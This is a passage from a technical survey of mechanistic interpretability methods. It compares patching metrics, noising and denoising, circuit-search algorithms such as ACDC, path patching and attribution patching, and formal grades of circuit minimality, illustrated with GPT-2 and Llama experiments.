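| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 0.01 |

The logit difference rises by 2 in every row. Measuring the effect in probability gives more weight to components that act when the model is undecided. Log probability changes when the probability is low but barely moves once the model is nearly certain.

Probability also cannot fall below zero, which explains the wrong result for head 11.10. The corrupted prompts had already made "Mary" so improbable that a harmful head could reach the threshold only by removing almost all the remaining probability. Zhang and Nanda then replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which reduced the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005. With probability as the metric, the test now missed both negative name movers. It still detected them with the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

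Changing the metric can reverse a conclusion about where a fact is stored. For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of the MLPs at the last token of the subject's name by their total effect at its middle tokens. A ratio above 1 means the effect is larger at the last token.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

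In three of the four combinations, most of the effect is at the last token, though only narrowly in one of them. In the fourth, most of it is at the middle tokens.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference as a metric. Heimersheim and Nanda do too, but they warn that it can rise either because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. A patch that destroys the model's ability to tell the right name from the wrong one brings the difference to 0, which counts as restoring half the behaviour on the scale from corrupted to clean. Checking the two logits separately would reveal the mistake.

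Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids choosing particular answers by comparing the whole output:

KL = Σ *P*(*t*) log [*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*)]

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability of token *t* in the reference run, *Q*(*t*) is its probability in the patched run, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. KL is zero if the two outputs are identical and positive otherwise, so it detects both helpful and harmful components without distinguishing between them. It also detects changes unrelated to Mary or John. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that if the metric measures only distance from the corrupted run, a patch can score highly by moving the output away from both runs. The study corrects for this by subtracting the distance from the clean run.

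Its corrected version of KL performed about as well as the logit difference. In *Weight Patching* (2026), KL and a metric based on the model's internal activations also identified nearly the same components. Neither result contradicts Zhang and Nanda, who found that metrics disagreed most clearly when one of them was plain probability.

### The threshold

Even a perfectly measured effect needs a cut-off to give a yes or no, and the common cut-off of two standard deviations above the mean depends on which other components are in the comparison. Suppose that among 144 heads, one has an effect of 1, another has 0.15 and the rest have none. The mean is 0.008 and the standard deviation is 0.084, so the cut-off is 0.176 and the head with 0.15 is a no. Without the strongest head, the cut-off drops to 0.026 and the head with 0.15 becomes a clear yes, although its effect is the same.

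Accuracy marks each prompt right or wrong before averaging. A patch that cuts the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5 leaves the right name ahead, so accuracy doesn't change, while a smaller shift from 0.2 to −0.1 turns a right answer into a wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous metrics for finding components. They consider accuracy more suitable for confirming a finished circuit, when the aim is to check whether the model still gets the answer right.

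Averaging can hide an effect completely. For example, when the correct answer is "Mary", a head that always favours the first name helps if the sentence begins "Mary and John" and does equal harm if it begins "John and Mary". Its average effect on the logit difference is zero over a dataset with equal numbers of both orders. Averaging the absolute effect, or reporting each order separately, would reveal it. KL would also reveal it, because its values are never negative and so can't cancel.

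### The direction

Noising and denoising start from opposite ends, and they can give opposite answers when components work together. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways in which two components, A₁ and A₂, can feed a third. In an AND gate both are necessary, in an OR gate either is enough, and in an ADDER their contributions add up. Chen and colleagues built each gate in a one-layer toy model. Each input is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, except that A₂ contributes 1.5 in the ADDER. If *s* is the sum of the inputs, the outputs are max(0, *s* − 1) for AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − *s*) for OR and *s* for ADDER:

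| A₁ | A₂ | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Noising starts in the bottom row and corrupts one input. Corrupting either AND input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so noising finds both. The OR output stays at 1 because the other input is still 1, so noising misses both OR inputs. Denoising starts in the top row and restores one input. Restoring either OR input raises the output to 1, so denoising finds both, but the AND output stays at 0 because it needs both inputs. The ADDER output changes under both noising and denoising. Zero and mean ablation also start from a clean run, so they behave like noising.

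Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical AND in a language model. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer that responds to the two words together. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. When denoising starts from a prompt of random words, restoring the head's output has no effect because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but only because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. A yes from denoising can therefore identify a late component and miss the earlier ones it depends on.

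#### Combining the two directions

Chen and colleagues run one search with noising and another with denoising to find edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. They classify edges found only by noising as part of an AND, those found only by denoising as part of an OR, and those found by both as part of an ADDER.

They tested this on GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component and measuring the change in KL. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one in the AND group, but much more in the ADDER group. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this is largely true by definition, because the OR group consists of edges that noising missed. On the IOI task, the inputs to an AND usually came from different classes of head, while the inputs to an OR almost always came from the same class. For example, several induction heads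 could each supply the same S-inhibition head. This is better evidence that the gates are real, and it agrees with what Wang and colleagues found about the classes by other means.

The combined search also gives more complete circuits. Removing one of its circuits did more damage than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, for sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Its results also varied less from run to run. With one search method and 5,000 edges, two noising-only circuits for IOI differed by about 510 more edges, on average, than two combined circuits did. A noising search that leaves each discarded edge corrupted will usually find one input of an OR, and the order of the tests determines which one.

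Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits were no more faithful than the noising-only ones. This matches the truth table, because one input of an OR is enough to reproduce the behaviour. A high faithfulness score therefore can't show that a search has found every component involved.

The classification also depends on the thresholds. If noising returns many more edges than denoising, some ADDER edges will appear only in the longer list and be misclassified as AND edges. Chen and colleagues make the two lists the same length. This kept their measure of misclassification acceptably low, but it is still an assumption. They also derive their rules for gates that feed the output directly. Suppose instead that a behaviour appears if A and B are both clean or if C is clean. Corrupting A does nothing because C is still clean, and restoring A alone does nothing because B is still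 corrupted. Both tests therefore give a no for A, and the same is true for B.

If components' contributions simply add up, the effect measured for one component should stay the same after another changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this on the IOI circuit. They changed an S-inhibition head and then measured the effect of a name mover that it feeds, setting the name mover's output directly so that it could not respond to the change. In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size. They treat this result, which covers one connection, as exploratory. The effects of layers do not always add up. When Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent MLPs together on factual recall, the peak effect was 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects.

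A search therefore can't safely discard a component after a no in either direction. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for networks that store information redundantly: a negative ablation is not in itself evidence that a component is unimportant, and a positive patch is not evidence that it is necessary. For a given set of prompts, replacement value, metric and threshold, the four possible answers support these conclusions:

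| Test | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Noising or ablation | The behaviour needs this component's clean output while the rest of the network is clean, unless the replacement value itself caused the damage. Other components may be just as necessary. | The rest of the network can maintain the behaviour without it. The component may still be one input of an OR. |
| Denoising | The component's clean output is enough to restore the behaviour, unless the patch activated an unnatural pathway. Earlier components may have done the work, and other components may also be enough. | The component's clean output is not enough alone. The component may still be one input of an AND. |

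## Which search procedures have been run on real networks?

Few of the searches researchers have run on language models halve the candidates. Most test every candidate once, in an order that follows the structure of the network. Researchers measure the computation in forward passes, which are single runs of the model from input to output. A search can need many passes because each neuron is a separate candidate at every token position. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron candidates in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so testing them one by one would take 2.7 billion forward passes.

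### Sweeping a grid of layers and positions

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to study factual recall, limits the number of runs by starting with large components. In each denoising run, the researcher restores the residual stream vector at a different combination of layer and token position. Two more sweeps restore smaller components, one only the MLP outputs and the other only the attention outputs, usually in several adjacent layers at a time.

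GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a seven-token prompt gives 336 combinations of layer and token, and three sweeps over them take about 1,000 forward passes. The researcher's next test doesn't depend on earlier results, so a wrong result affects only the combination being tested. In a binary search, each result determines where to test next, so one wrong result can misdirect every later test.

The grid shows where restoring a vector brings the answer back, but not which later components read that vector.

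### Tracing back from the output

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit, tests the connections between components. It corrupts a component's output only on its way to one chosen receiver, and everything else that reads the output still gets the clean value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the effect of the connection from component *i* to component *j* as

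effect(*i* → *j*) = *M*(clean run) − *M*(clean run with *i* → *j* corrupted)

where *M* is the behaviour metric.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do this by giving every path its own copy of the input. Their two-layer network then becomes

*x*₀ + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *f*₁(*x*₂ + *f*₀(*x*₃))

Normally all four copies hold the same prompt. Putting the corrupted prompt only in *x*₃ tests whether *f*₁ uses the output of *f*₀, without changing what *f*₀ adds directly to the final sum.

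A search with path patching works backwards:

1. Take the output logits as the receiver and all attention heads as possible senders.
2. Corrupt the path from each sender to the receiver, one sender at a time, and measure the effect.
3. Add the senders whose effects pass the threshold to the circuit, and make each of them a receiver.
4. Test every head in an earlier layer as a sender to each new receiver. Repeat until no new heads pass.

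In GPT-2 small, the first round takes 144 tests. If it finds the three name movers, testing each one as a receiver takes another 336, because heads 9.6 and 9.9 have 108 earlier heads each and head 10.0 has 120. A no rules out only one route, so a head that fails as a sender to the logits can be tested again with each new receiver. A wrong no near the output is dangerous because if the first round missed the name movers, the search would never test what feeds them, and it could miss the S-inhibition heads too.

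Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, automated these steps. A head passes if its effect is enough standard deviations from the average, with a stricter threshold for earlier layers. If no sender exceeds a fixed minimum, the receiver gets no senders. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the automatic search found 21 heads, while the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand has 26. With all other heads corrupted, those 21 restored 97% of the logit difference.

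Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching to test a complete hypothesis at once. The researcher lists the paths thought to matter, corrupts all the others together and measures how much the model's loss changes on each token. Their example is a two-layer model with two induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", these heads help predict "athan". The simplest account of how the heads get their information explained only 28.2% of their effect.

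They then tested the three inputs of the induction heads separately. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the share explained from 64.1% to 86.2% for the information the induction heads copy, and from 48.7% to 72.6% for the information they use to search. A similar change had almost no effect for the third input, which marks the places the induction heads can attend to. The share explained by the combined hypothesis rose to 48.6%. A rejected hypothesis can show where to look next, but the researcher still has to propose the missing paths.

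### Deleting one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the backward search into an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every edge in the network and deletes as many as it can:

1. Begin at the output and work back towards the input, one component at a time.
2. For each edge into the current component, run the model with that edge corrupted, along with all the edges deleted so far.
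3. If the output moves away from the full model's by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Stop after testing every edge. The edges that remain are the circuit.

If *G* is the full model and *H* is the circuit so far, the condition for deleting an edge is

KL(*G*, *H* without the edge) − KL(*G*, *H*) < τ

Each test takes one forward pass over the set of prompts, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of edges. Conmy and colleagues divide GPT-2 small into about 32,900 edges when they count the inputs of each attention head separately. With a coarser division, one search for the IOI circuit took eight minutes on one A100 GPU. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

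The best-known result concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all found by an earlier manual study, and these covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a run with the threshold τ = 0.0575 kept nine attention heads, all from the published circuit.

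The threshold τ limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, a search with τ = 0.095 reduced 1,377 edges to 34. The final circuit had a KL divergence of 1.2 from the full model, nearly 13 times the threshold. Lowering τ to 0.005 cut the divergence to 0.33 but left 258 edges.

ACDC also tends to delete components that work against the behaviour. If the metric is the logit difference, deleting an edge to a negative name mover improves the score, so ACDC always deletes it. Conmy and colleagues never recovered these heads with that metric, and they recovered them with KL divergence only at very low thresholds. A run with τ = 0.00398 kept 443 edges, including edges to both negative name movers and to several heads outside the published circuit.

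Conmy and colleagues tried to fix the problem on the IOI task by keeping any edge that changes the logit difference in either direction, but this recovered the published circuit even less well.

The order of the tests also affects which circuit is found. In a toy model with an OR gate, ACDC kept only the second input it reached. In the two-layer induction model, visiting the heads of a layer in ascending order gave better circuits than the usual descending order.

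The replacement value matters even more. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separates the edges of a known circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and about 0.5 is chance. On a small transformer built to reverse lists, where the true circuit is certain, ACDC scored 0.20 with corrupted values and 1.00 with zeros. On the IOI task, using KL divergence, it scored 0.87 with corrupted values and 0.54 with zeros. Neither replacement value is best for every network, and researchers can't use this score to choose between them when the true circuit is unknown.

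### Halving the heads of a layer

The closest published case to binary splitting comes from spacecraft engineering. In *Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification*, Darm, Xie and Riccardi (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a description of a spacecraft or moon base and asked whether the design met a requirement. The model answered yes far too often, and they wanted to find attention heads they could use to make it more cautious.

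Their test is neither ablation nor patching. It steers the model by adding a fixed vector to the output of a head:

new output = *z* + α*v*

Here *z* is the head's normal output, and *v* is its average output on examples that show the desired behaviour minus its average output on examples that do not. The number α sets the size of the change. A yes means that changing these heads' outputs this way changes the model's answers as desired, but it does not show that the model normally relies on these heads.

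Darm and colleagues judge each test by precision and recall. Precision is the proportion of the model's yes answers that are correct, and recall is the proportion of satisfied requirements that the model recognises. The search runs as follows:

1. Put all the heads of each layer into a queue as one group. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the search starts with 32 groups.
2. Take a group from the queue and steer all its heads at the same strength. Raise α until precision reaches 1 or the output stops making sense. If precision reaches 1, lower α to see whether recall can improve.
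3. If precision and recall both exceed preset minimums, split the group in half and put both halves in the queue. If either falls short, do not split the group.
4. When the queue is empty, combine the best groups with one another, including groups from different layers, and test the combinations.

Suppose that a single head can change the answers, and that every group containing it passes. The search then takes 32 tests for the layers and two for each of five rounds of halving, for a total of 42, while testing every head would take 1,024. If every group passed, the search would take 2,016 tests.

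These tests take a lot of compute, because the model must write out its reasoning on about 32 examples at each strength. If every answer were 100 tokens long, testing one strength would take 3,200 forward passes.

Most layers had little influence, especially the early and late ones. Steering the strongest single head, head 24 in layer 14, gave perfect precision and a recall of 0.25 on the examples used for the search. Steering heads 21, 22 and 24 of that layer together raised recall to 0.30, and steering heads 7 and 8 of layer 13 gave 0.26. The reported combinations of heads from both layers had lower recall, between 0.19 and 0.23.

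Darm and colleagues then tried the two best sets of heads from layer 14 on 40 new requirements, half of which were satisfied. The table gives the results for a single answer and for the majority of six answers.

| Version of the model | Precision, one answer | Recall, one answer | Precision, majority of six | Recall, majority of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
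| Fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Head 24 steered | 0.93 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Heads 21, 22 and 24 steered | 0.78 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The search found a single head, out of 1,024, that changes the model's answers. But the perfect precision is based on very few cases, because at a recall of 0.07 the steered model recognised only one or two of the 20 satisfied requirements.

Every group that the search keeps has passed a test of its own. In this respect it is safer than a binary search, which can end at a head nobody has tested. Its weakness is that it never splits a group that fails. Such a group could hide several kinds of useful head:

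- **A head that needs a strong push.** Head 24 worked best alone at a strength of 24.9. Steering all 32 heads of a layer that hard might make the output incoherent first.
- **A head that others in the group counteract.** Steering them together could leave the answers unchanged.
- **A head that works only with a partner in another layer.** The first stage never tests groups from different layers, and only groups that pass can enter the final combinations.

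If two heads in opposite halves of a layer work only together, the layer passes the test but each half fails. The search keeps the whole layer as a candidate but doesn't identify which heads matter. Darm and colleagues did not later test the heads in failed groups, so the number of useful heads they missed is unknown.

### Group tests that postpone instead of discarding

Kramár and colleagues tried three searches that use group tests without discarding any group. They were looking for the components with the largest individual effects, measured by noising each one alone. They used the group tests only to choose which components to check first.

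The simplest search divides the components at random into blocks of equal size. It noises each block as a whole, ranks the blocks by the size of the effect, and then tests the components one at a time, starting with those in the highest-ranked block. Larger blocks need fewer group tests but contain more irrelevant components to check.

The hierarchical search avoids this trade-off by putting small blocks inside larger ones:

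1. Test the largest blocks.
2. Take the block with the largest effect so far, split it into smaller blocks and give them its place in the ranking.
3. Test these smaller blocks and rank them by their own effects, but never above the block they came from.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, recording the effect whenever a block contains only one component.

The search moves a block forward when the effect is large and back when it is small. With enough forward passes, the search would reach every component.

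The third method noises many random subsets, including each component with probability *p*. It estimates the effect of a component *n* as

average effect of subsets with *n* − average effect of subsets without *n*

Every forward pass provides information about every component and can use a different prompt, whereas the block searches must repeat their tests for each prompt.

All three methods assume that the effect of noising a group of components is approximately the sum of *I*(*n*) over its members, where *I*(*n*) is the effect of noising component *n* alone. Even when this holds exactly, if noising one member raises the metric by 1 and noising another lowers it by 1, noising the group has no effect, so the group goes to the back of the queue even though it contains two important components.

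Interactions cause a different error. Kramár and colleagues prove that if components interact only in pairs, the random-subset method gives on average

*I*(*n*) + *p* × (sum of the interactions between *n* and every other component)

Suppose two heads form an OR gate, so that noising either one alone does nothing and noising both lowers the metric by 1. With *p* = 0.1, the method estimates an effect of −0.1 for each head. This is an error by the paper's definition, because neither head has an effect alone. The estimate is a useful clue for a researcher who wants the whole mechanism, but it would be discarded when each head is then checked individually.

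### Estimating first and testing afterwards

These searches were cheaper than testing components in random order, but attribution patching was cheaper still. It uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the metric changes as a component's output changes. The estimate is

(corrupted output − clean output) × gradient at the clean output

For a vector, the researcher multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. One backward pass calculates the gradients for all components, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every effect on a pair of prompts. The researcher then patches the components individually, starting with those that have the largest estimated effects.

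An idealised example shows the scale of the saving. Suppose that 100 of a million components matter and the rest do nothing.

| Method | Approximate number of tests |
|---|---|
| Test every component | 1,000,000 |
| Random blocks of 1,000 | 96,000 |
| Repeated halving, with no cancellation | 2,700 |
| Gradient estimate with a perfect ranking | 100, plus the passes for the estimate |

Real rankings are imperfect, so Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes each method needed to find and check the components with the largest true effects in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching clearly beat the other methods on prompts about names and cities and did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text fragments.

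Because the individual checks remove components that the gradient overrates, the ranking only has to put the important components near the top, and its estimates of their effects can be quite inaccurate. The method also suits small components, such as neurons and heads, because changing one of them usually changes the network's activity only a little, so a straight line approximates the effect well. Kramár and colleagues are less confident about using it on whole layers.

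#### Two ways to miss an important component

If an important component gets a very small estimate, the researcher may never test it, which is a more serious problem. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such underestimates.

A gradient-based estimate can be far too small when an attention weight is saturated. A head's attention weight lies between 0 and 1, and when it is close to either end, small changes in the score behind it barely affect it. Suppose the weight on "Mary" is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), where the score *s* is 10 on the clean prompt and −10 on the corrupted one. The weight actually falls from almost 1 to almost 0. But the gradient at *s* = 10 is only 0.000045, so for a score change of −20 the estimated fall is only 0.0009.

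The fix is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation, which occurs when a component raises the metric directly but lowers it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −0.99 and reduces the estimated total to 0.01. For one neuron whose effect attribution patching badly underestimated, the direct effect was 12.2 times the total.

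Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. This requires an extra backward pass for each layer. They call the version with both remedies AtP\* and add a statistical bound on the effect of any component it still misses. Cancellation often affects a component on some prompts and not others, so blocking the gradient helps less when the researcher averages over many prompts.

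### How the searches compare

Attribution can score edges as well as components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that on the Python documentation task, attribution's estimates of edge effects explained only about 27% of the variation in the exact effects measured by patching. Edge attribution still recovered known circuits better than ACDC, because recovering a circuit depends more on ranking the edges correctly than on estimating the size of each effect.

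Learned masks avoid separate tests. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes one such method, edge pruning, which gives each edge an adjustable mask and trains all the masks together by gradient descent. The training objective favours circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour with few edges. The researcher then rounds each mask to either keep or delete its edge. This method accounts for how edges work together, but it replaces a series of interpretable answers with one large optimisation.

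The broadest comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), which includes tasks on names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The method's score is the average distance of these circuits from perfect faithfulness, so lower scores are better.

Exact edge patching is the closest of the methods to ACDC, which is not included. Both test every edge with a forward pass, but exact edge patching tests each one in an otherwise intact model. The mask method is uniform gradient sampling, which Li and Janson developed.

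| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edge scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Edge attribution, one gradient | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution, gradients at several inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Edge attribution, gradients at several activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

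The two versions that use several gradients compute them at five steps between the corrupted and clean values, then average them. This reduces the saturation problem, because some of the steps fall where the attention weight is changing quickly. The version that varies the inputs performed best on average across the benchmark.

Exact tests did much worse than estimates on Qwen2.5, which is surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they used fewer examples, and measuring edges separately may not predict what happens when many are removed together. But attribution also measures edges separately, and the learned mask, which considers them jointly, did not do best either. The small sample may therefore explain much of the difference.

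Exact patching also failed on a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit. It scored 0.28 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the circuit's edges, while random scores got 0.44. Edge attribution scored between 0.71 and 0.81, and the learned mask scored 0.74. These results are evidence against ranking edges by separate tests, but they don't show how ACDC would perform, because ACDC tests each edge with its earlier deletions in place.

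*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark: combining the rankings from several methods, and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. ACDC is still used alongside the newer methods. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), a study of whether circuits explain a model's errors, uses ACDC, edge attribution with five gradient steps, and edge pruning.

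Andersen and colleagues' method, accelerated path patching, filters out some heads before running path patching on the rest. The filtering takes little compute and uses weights and activations to identify heads that appear unimportant. One filter uses only the clean prompts, the other uses the difference between clean and corrupted prompts, and the method keeps any head that passes either. This removes 56% of the heads on average.

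The accelerated search reduced computation by a factor of 2.5 to 15 across four models and five tasks. Its circuits restored 70% of the logit difference on average, compared with 76% for path patching on the full model. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it found 18 of the 21 heads in the full search's circuit and added one other. The filter had already removed two of the three missing heads.

The loss was much larger in GPT-2 large, where path patching alone found 193 heads for the same task. The filter kept 103 of them, and the accelerated search ended with 92. Those 92 heads restored 68% of the logit difference, compared with 93% for the 193. AtP\* and accelerated path patching both start with an estimate that takes little compute, but AtP\* uses it to rank the components, so a researcher can continue down the list. In accelerated path patching, later tests cannot recover a head that Andersen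 and colleagues' filter has removed.

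## What does a short search guarantee about the components it returns?

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ groups, and a binary search tests at most eight of them. Eight tests can't rule out every smaller group that would work just as well, so the search may return components that the behaviour does not need. How many it returns depends on the search method, the order of the tests and whether monotonicity holds.

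### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four grades of minimality. All of them require a faithful circuit, meaning one that passes whatever yes-or-no test of faithfulness the researcher has chosen, such as a maximum KL divergence from the full model. From weakest to strongest, the grades are:

- **Quasi-minimal:** at least one component is a breaking point, meaning that removing it makes the circuit unfaithful.
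- **Locally minimal:** every component is a breaking point. This is the same as 1-minimality, which the debugging algorithm ddmin guarantees.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of components, large or small, makes the circuit unfaithful.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components.

Their example is a network of six components with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The network combines the components' outputs with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of values are 1, and 0 otherwise, so two equal values cancel out.

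| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| *v*₁ | *x*₂ |
| *v*₂ and *v*₃ | *x*₁ |
| *v*₄ and *v*₅ | *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ |
| *v*₆ | 0 |

The full network always outputs *x*₂, so a circuit is faithful if it also outputs *x*₂ for every input. The component *v*₁ does this alone, so it is cardinally minimal. The pair *v*₂ and *v*₄ is subset-minimal, because *x*₁ cancels out to leave *x*₂ and neither component is enough by itself. The set *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ is only locally minimal, because removing any one of the three changes the output but removing *v*₂ and *v*₃ together does not. All six components together are only quasi-minimal, because *v*₆ does nothing.

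Hadad and colleagues instead illustrate quasi-minimality with *v*₁ to *v*₅, and say that this set meets no stricter definition. But it is locally minimal by their own definition. None of the five components always outputs 0, so leaving out any one changes the result for some input.

### A breaking point in eight tests

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, show that binary search can always find a quasi-minimal circuit. Put the components in any order and add them one at a time, starting with none. The empty set is unfaithful and the full model is faithful, so at some point adding a single component must turn an unfaithful set into a faithful one. The search finds such a point as follows:

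1. Test the set made up of the first half of the list.
2. If it is faithful, look for the change in the first half. If not, look in the second half.
3. Repeat until a faithful set and an unfaithful set differ by one component. Return the faithful set, with that component as its breaking point.

The search works without monotonicity because the remaining stretch of the list always has an unfaithful set at one end and a faithful set at the other. Unlike an ordinary binary search, it has tested both of the final sets, unless one is the empty set or the full model. It takes about log₂ *n* tests, or eight for 144 heads and 16 for the 32,900 edges that Conmy and colleagues counted in GPT-2 small.

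But the result says nothing about the other components in the returned set, and the breaking point may matter only because of what else is in that set. The XOR network shows how much depends on the order of the list:

| Components included | Order *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄, *v*₅, *v*₆ | Order *v*₄, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₁, *v*₅, *v*₆ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| First one | Faithful | Unfaithful |
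| First two | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| First three | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| First four | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| First five | Faithful | Faithful |
| All six | Faithful | Faithful |

In the first order, the search tests three components, then one (1.5 rounded down). Both sets are faithful, so it returns *v*₁ alone, the best possible answer. If it had rounded up, it would have returned *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃, with *v*₃ as the breaking point. Hadad and colleagues print a version that removes components from the front of the list instead, and in this order that version returns all six.

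In the second order, the search finds that the first three components are unfaithful, as are the first four, but the first five are faithful. It returns those five and identifies *v*₅ as the breaking point. Removing *v*₅ from this set changes the output, but *v*₁, which is also in the set, is enough on its own. The search also misses that the first two components in the list are enough together.

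### Testing every component

A slower search tests each component once and deletes it if the circuit stays faithful without it. ACDC does this with edges. One pass over *n* components takes *n* tests, but a component that the search keeps early may become unnecessary later. Suppose component B disrupts the behaviour and component A only counteracts B. If the search tests A first, it has to keep A. It can then delete B, which makes A unnecessary.

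Repeating the passes until one deletes nothing gives a locally minimal circuit. In the worst case, each pass deletes only one component, so *n* components require *n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1 tests, a total that grows with the square of *n*. For 144 heads, the total is 10,440 tests.

This extra work may not produce a smaller circuit. On the XOR network, exhaustive removal takes 11 tests and returns *v*₁ to *v*₅ whatever order it tries the components in, because *v*₆ is the only component it can remove. The binary search that happened to start with *v*₁ found a one-component circuit in two tests.

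Hadad and colleagues show that the excess has no limit. In their example network, one neuron carries the answer to the output, while other neurons form pairs that add and subtract equal amounts. Removing one member of a pair spoils the output, but removing both has no effect. With 71 such pairs, the network has 144 components, and exhaustive removal keeps all of them although two are enough. Exact cancellation on this scale is artificial, but Kramár and colleagues found partial cancellation in language models.

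### What monotonicity adds

If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful (monotonicity), a single pass of *n* tests gives a subset-minimal circuit, meaning one that contains no smaller faithful circuit. Suppose the result did contain a smaller faithful circuit, and take a component of the result that the smaller circuit lacks. When the search tested that component, the rest of the set still included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity the rest was faithful and the search would have deleted the component. With monotonicity, 144 tests therefore guarantee more than 10,440 tests do without it.

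Binary search also benefits, because every faithful circuit inside the returned set must now include the breaking point. A researcher can therefore keep that component and search the rest of the set for the next one. A search that ends with three heads out of 144 takes at most 27 tests, including a check after finding each head. For a circuit of 26 heads, a single pass over all 144 takes fewer tests than binary search.

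A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. Suppose a behaviour appears if A is present or if B and C are both present. A pass that tests A first will delete it, because B and C are still there, and then keep both B and C. A pass that tests B first will delete B and then C, leaving only A.

#### A test that is monotonic by design

Monotonicity depends on the faithfulness test as well as on the network. Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds for a particularly strict test, which requires the circuit to match the full model on every input in a chosen range. The match must hold whatever values the components outside the circuit take, as long as the network could produce those values on inputs from the same range or a wider one.

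When a component joins the circuit, it computes its own value instead of taking every possible value in turn, so the larger circuit is tested only under conditions that the smaller one has already passed. This is not guaranteed with zero or mean ablation, because adding a component replaces a constant with a value that the earlier test did not include.

The proof requires that when some components take their values from one input and the rest from another, the mixture is a state the network could reach on a single input. The two neurons in Grant and colleagues' example, whose normal activations fill a disc, break this condition. Most networks with several layers probably break it too, because activations in later layers depend on those in earlier ones. For a language model under ordinary ablation, researchers have to measure how often monotonicity fails.

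### Circuits and blocking sets

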